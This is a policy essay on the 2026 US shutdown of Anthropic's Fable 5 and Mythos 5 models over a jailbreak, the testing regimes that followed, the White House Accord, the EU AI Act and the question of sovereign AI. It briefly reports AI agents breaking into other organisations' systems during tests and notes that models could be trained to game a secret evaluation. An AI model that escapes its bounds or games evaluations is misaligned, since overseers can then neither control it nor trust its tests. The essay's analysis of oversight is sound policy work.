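The administration's case is stronger on substance than on procedure. A company with detailed knowledge of Fable 5 had shown officials a jailbreak that, in Sacks's words, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He presented the order as a last resort against Anthropic, which he said had put sales ahead of safety. Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview off the market in April because it feared misuse, so officials had reason to worry about a jailbreak of a newer model. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says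 the company had written the legal case against itself. Waiting for complete evidence is also risky, because officials can restore a model they stopped by mistake but cannot undo a successful attack.

A nationality rule was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a bank's security team in London could not. Peter Swire, a scholar of privacy law, told Scientific American that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". If he is right, the order achieved its goal only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

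About 100 security specialists, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter against the order. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while attackers kept their own tools, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. This was clearly true of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had supplied for defence and to which parts of the NSA lost access, but less true of Fable 5, whose safeguards already blocked much security work.

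The experts' objection also partly conflicts with Anthropic's defence. The company tested several weaker models and found that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration Amazon obtained. If so, the order did little to stop attackers from doing this work, but defenders could also have done it with another model. Defenders lost more on harder tasks, where Mythos 5 was ahead of all other models.

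Few of the critics denied that governments have the right to regulate AI models. AI Village, a security group that helped draft the open letter, accepted that right in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) and asked for a more transparent process. Days before the shutdown, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He complained that the June order was based on no such assessment, or at least none that anyone outside the government could see.

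### How officials learned of the risk

The government took much longer to establish what Fable 5 could do than to stop it. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. They found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Amazon's researchers then found a narrow jailbreak, and the Commerce Department acted on it three days after release.

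Kessler denied that a telephone call had prompted the order. He told Congress that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, carries out such assessments. The department has not published an evaluation to support the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if its account is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that the government had cited as a reason to stop the model.

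The state's knowledge depended heavily on private companies. Amazon supplied the warning, and Anthropic did much of the testing that put it in context. Amazon's interests as Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor conflict. A tip from such a company may be valuable, but officials need their own staff to check it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported doubts about how much cybersecurity talent remained in the administration.

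### Testing before release

American officials examine models before public release mainly through CAISI. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. On 5 May 2026, it announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an article on the AI-written news site Machine Herald. Its staff can test the models in classified facilities, but the centre has no power of its own to block a release.

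President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA a central role as well. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The text makes this access voluntary, although Fried described it as compulsory. The president added that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

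Ten days later, Commerce required a licence for two models. This did not contradict the order's wording, because Trump had ruled out licensing only under that section and had left agencies' existing powers untouched. But the administration had rejected general licensing as a burden on innovation, so it could only send one-off letters when a particular model worried it. With a published licensing rule, every developer would have known what to expect.

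The companies bargained over the length of the government's early access. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months at hacking, 90 days would use up half of that lead before outside defenders saw the model, and 30 days uses up a sixth. But a shorter period gives officials less time to find weaknesses, and even weeks of testing Fable 5 did not reveal the weakness Amazon found.

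The NSA, which has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, could use a new model to look for flaws to exploit while few others have the model. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses the models, which might prevent this, but outsiders can't check because the administration has not published the framework that would contain those conditions.

Officials tried the approach on OpenAI before any framework existed. In June, the US government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6, which according to Axios was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected a staggered release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first.

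In OpenAI's own tests, the model fell short of the company's most serious danger level for hacking. It found the beginnings of an exploit in Firefox and Chrome but did not produce a working one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to attack its own safeguards. A government tester with a month and a small budget cannot easily match that, so much of what officials know about a model will still come from its developer.

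The agencies finished the framework by the start of August. The order required secrecy only for the hacking test and allowed it for the threshold, but the administration withheld the rest too. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. The large companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that other developers did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework.

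Officials have good reason to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on it, but that reason does not apply to the procedure. If officials published how they choose trusted partners, for example, rival companies could tell whether the government was favouring some of them.

### The White House Accord

The framework concerns what users can do with models. By September, officials also had to deal with models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had reported four cases of its own, and Meta had reported a testing incident.

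On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

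Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that its terms amount to telling the companies to police themselves. The signatories accepted that the measures might later become law, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

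The arrangement closely resembles the way listed companies have their accounts audited, but financial auditors work to common standards and can lose their licences if they do the job badly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner and, within limits the companies will set, the method of testing.

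After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced a timetable in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce a process for internal controls that keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. Because the dates are public, outsiders can check whether the companies meet them.

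### Binding powers in Europe

The European Union has given its regulators powers that the American agencies lack. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

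A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $67 billion a year. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when the company was much smaller, so a fine imposed in 2026 would be much lower. A company growing this fast may care more about losing European customers than about the fine.

The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers against a frontier company. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins by their agents, including whether any European organisation had been harmed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

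Both companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption covers the escapes, European officials can inspect a model on sale but may have no say over a more capable one still in the laboratory that can already attack someone else's computers. American officials see some models before release, but only because the companies let them.

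The Commission also acts more slowly than Commerce, which stopped two models in an evening. A formal European investigation will begin, at the earliest, about five months after the Hugging Face break-in in July. But the Commission has to follow published rules, and companies can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel a fine. A government that needs both speed and fairness could let officials suspend a model immediately for a short, fixed period and then require them to justify the decision to a court.

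### If a company declines

| Arrangement | Status | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | CAISI cannot block the release |
| Early access under the June order | Voluntary | No penalty in the order, but Commerce may require an export licence |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
| Export licence requirement | Binding | Fines or prison |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Fines and possible removal from the European market |

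The early-access arrangement is less voluntary in practice than in law. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer can lawfully refuse, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. The accord carries no comparable threat, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon is known to have suffered for not signing.

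Kessler's tools work best against companies that do not release their models' weights, because the export regulations largely exempt software that its maker has published for anyone to use. The Commerce Department could perhaps send a letter before an American developer released a model's weights, if officials knew in time what the model could do.

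## What governments without frontier firms can control

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic is an American company. Other governments had no part in the decision, but people and organisations in their countries lost access to the model on the same night. A country without a frontier AI firm depends on a foreign company, which chooses whom to serve and on what terms, and on that company's host state, which can overrule the choice.

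It can be hard to tell whether a firm or its government is responsible for withholding a model. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its new Mythos 5.1 model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Anthropic gave no explanation, and that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. It isn't public whether that request prompted Anthropic's decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had reversed its position by 11 October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. But he added that a country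 relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The United States, France and Kenya have different degrees of control over frontier AI. The US government doesn't own or operate Claude, but it regulates the company that does and can cut off access. France helps set the European Union's rules on which models companies may sell there, and it has its own developer, Mistral, whose models trail the American ones. Kenya can also regulate AI within its borders, but a frontier company would lose little by leaving the Kenyan market. The view that states keep decisive control is well supported for the United States, partly supported for France and hardly supported for Kenya.

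### Access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. A whole country could become as vulnerable as a poorly equipped hospital or water utility if its adversaries attacked with frontier models that its own defenders could not use. Even before such models existed, Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware.

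The June order showed that a foreign government can end this access within hours. However, Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as mostly in the future, because basic security failings account for most successful break-ins. They think a government with little money would almost certainly get more protection from fixing those failings than from training a model.

Countries also benefit from defensive work done elsewhere. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be fixed before they could exploit it. A government's own access to such AI tools matters more for programs that nobody else uses, such as its tax system.

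### How allies read the June shutdown

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian, France, three days after the shutdown. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He pressed the United States to share access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Andrea Renda, a Brussels policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

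French politicians from across the political spectrum drew the same lesson. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* reports that Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for faster support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, wanted to direct national savings into digital infrastructure. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

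Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order singled out foreigners because the available law did, and that his fellow Europeans were wrong to see it as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When they turned to the law, by his account, export control was the only tool they could use immediately, and it applies to foreigners. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production rather than halt it, and no American agency can recall AI software as regulators recall a drug.

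This explanation is convincing for the first two weeks, when nobody could use the models, but it fits the next few days less well. When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, American organisations got Mythos 5 back before those abroad. The September request to keep new models from British testers also treated an ally differently from American agencies. Washington may not have set out to cut off its allies in June, but within two weeks it was deciding access partly by nationality.

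Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, concludes that access to AI has become a foreign policy tool that the United States can use without its allies' consent. She and Christakis disagree more about the intention than about the danger. He accepts that one government cut off the whole world's access to a frontier model at short notice.

Allies kept working with Washington while Fable 5 was offline, and in late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain agreement. After Commerce lifted the controls, the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Access required the company's agreement as well as Washington's permission.

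### What national programmes have bought

Many governments have responded to this dependence by funding "sovereign AI", meaning data centres, models or datasets under national control. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, counts 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023.

Sovereign AI projects start from a weak position. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. That figure comes from a rather old Epoch AI analysis, dated June 2025, and describes where the computers are, not who controls them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Veld and Baker, estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent, by investment value, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American law can therefore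 reach many computers in other countries.

Writers on the subject often repeat that about 70 per cent of national projects have a foreign partner. That was the figure in April 2026. By the August update, the share with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31 to 37 per cent, which leaves 63 per cent with one. Four-fifths of those involve an American company:

*share of projects with an American partner = 0.63 × 0.8 ≈ 50%*

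The count includes only partners that projects disclose, so it can miss suppliers. The disclosed partners of A.X K1, a large South Korean model, are all Korean, but its developers trained it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has spent the most freely, reportedly putting about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and agreed a framework with Washington for a vast data centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The UAE has probably bought better access than most countries, but its programme still depends on American chips and is subject to American rules.

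The EU has kept more of its legal independence but has less computing power. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and help fund four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have only about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI company. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

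In June, the Commission proposed a wider package that would need an estimated €422 billion over a decade, but did not say where all the money would come from. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Nolan quotes Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, as calling the package "very feeble".

Kenya cannot spend on this scale. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kenya offers foreign partners geothermal power for a data centre campus and relies on their hardware and platforms. This could bring investment and some computing capacity, but the partners would still control most of what makes the site useful. Public projects in Africa can be very small. For example, the University of Cape Town's shared computing service for African researchers has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million.

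### What is within reach

Almost none of these countries can afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training one will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined government can build something like last year's model, but frontier models will have improved by the time it finishes.

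Other kinds of control cost much less. Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough estimates:

| What a government can do | Approximate cost | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A service that continues if a foreign supplier withdraws |
| Control the data that models use and audit the systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Less foreign access to sensitive information |
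| Adapt an open-weight model to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Better service in neglected languages and fields |
| Test models and train staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The ability to judge and use what it obtains |

A model that performs below the frontier can still be useful to a government. Switzerland trained one such model, Apertus, from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model outperforms one of Meta's Llama models at that task. The canton gave up general ability that it did not need and kept the documents under its own control.

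Much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which fixes to install first, does not require a frontier model. Finding new flaws in a power grid's software is harder, and a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker's model finds.

Testing also depends partly on access. Britain has some of the world's best AI evaluators, but they could not examine Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic's cooperation. They can test a model without anyone's permission once they have downloaded its weights.

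In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas advises governments to ask which uses of AI make independence worth paying for. She cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade dominated by a few suppliers. This is less reassuring for frontier AI than for most imports, because the main alternative to an American supplier is a Chinese one.

### Chinese open-weight models as insurance

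The best open-weight models are Chinese, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that a ministry keeps on its own machines. CNAS found Chinese base models in six countries' projects by mid-2026, and almost none before 2025. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE use Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model with direct help from a Chinese company, reportedly on a closed base model, so it may depend more on that company than the other five do on Alibaba.

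More governments have so far built on an American model than on a Chinese one. Llama appears in 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose their base. A good reason to choose a Chinese model is that the leading ones are much stronger than Llama. Protection against a shutdown is not by itself a reason, because a stored copy of Llama is as hard to take away as a stored copy of Qwen.

Having a model's weights protects a government only if it also has somewhere to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3 as a service. A ministry that rents those chips from an American cloud company still depends on American law. In July 2026, start-ups and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly protested after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Such restrictions could force an American cloud company to stop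 hosting a model, but a ministry would keep any copy it had stored itself. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, own enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching over.

The protection weakens with time. If open models trail closed ones by about six months at hacking and Chinese companies then stop publishing, a stored copy falls further behind:

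*months behind after a year without new releases ≈ 6 + 12 = 18*

China has proposed restricting exports of some AI hacking tools. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, University of Tübingen researcher Matthias Hein warns that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights. He wants Europe to have several developers of its own.

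A defence ministry may also be unwilling to connect a Chinese model to its networks even after testing it, because tests can miss a hidden weakness. But for a hospital or tax office facing a shutdown of a few weeks, a tested copy on domestic machines is a good backup. It would have been little use in June 2026, because Anthropic's older models stayed online and were probably a simpler substitute.

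### Why GPS is an imperfect precedent

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though its ally the United States already ran GPS. The United States had deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with frontier AI, because countries never fully trust a promise of access that the supplier can break.

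The comparison with Galileo explains why allies want their own AI, but it is less useful for predicting whether they will succeed. A navigation system's job is fairly stable, so once Galileo could tell a ship where it was, later improvements to GPS did not matter much. But a European model that matched today's frontier would be out of date within a year, and Europe would have to keep paying to catch up. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose their value quickly.

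Navigation satellites can also serve any number of receivers at no extra cost, whereas each additional user of an AI model needs computing power. If the company that trains the model is private, its government has to worry about the company's choices as well as Washington's. France would have more influence over Mistral than over Anthropic, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a domestic company can still refuse its government.

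In one way, AI is easier to replace than GPS was. Governments can download a fairly good substitute today, whereas Europe spent years launching satellites before Galileo was useful.

### What dependent states can withhold

A government without a frontier firm may still control something that AI companies or their host state want. According to The Decoder, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build competitors to models like Fable 5. He thinks it should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

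Access to a large market is the most obvious bargaining tool. AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States, which gives them a reason to resist shutdowns. The EU can also fine them or remove their models from sale. But these powers act on the company, and in June Anthropic could not have lawfully served Europeans even if it had wanted to. Removing a model from sale also does not help a government that is trying to keep access to it.

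A government can pressure Washington directly with trade threats, but it risks retaliation. In August 2025, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that penalised American technology companies. A country with no chips of its own would probably suffer first.

The Netherlands has a rarer advantage because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. If the Dutch government blocked exports of new machines, it would slow the production of future chips but would not affect the AI models running today. It would also hurt the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC before it hurt an American AI company. ASML also relies on American parts.

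Countries with spare power and land can use them to bargain over new data centres. A government has the most to offer before construction, when it can ask for a guaranteed share of the computing power or notice before a shutdown. Afterwards, it can cut off the electricity or seize the building, which the company cannot move. But seizing the chips would not give the government the models that run on them, and would scare away other investors. Hosting data centres may be Kenya's best source of bargaining power, though it has to compete with every other country that has cheap electricity.

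A group of countries could have more bargaining power than any one of its members. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone and should pool its capabilities with other middle powers. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such a group could ask Washington to publish its criteria for restrictions, consult in advance, exempt allies, and provide remedies when access ends.

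Governments that form a coalition would still have to agree on what to risk for each other. The Dutch government, for example, might hesitate to endanger ASML's business to protect Canada's access to an AI model. Sharing expertise is easier. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will explore coordinated testing.

The United States has been reluctant to join such arrangements. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported in October that the G7 had agreed to work more closely on AI safety. But the United States had declined to back a French proposal for a G7 group to test frontier models and share information about incidents, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). France published its own summary of the October meeting instead of a joint statement, and plans to raise the proposal again in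 December.
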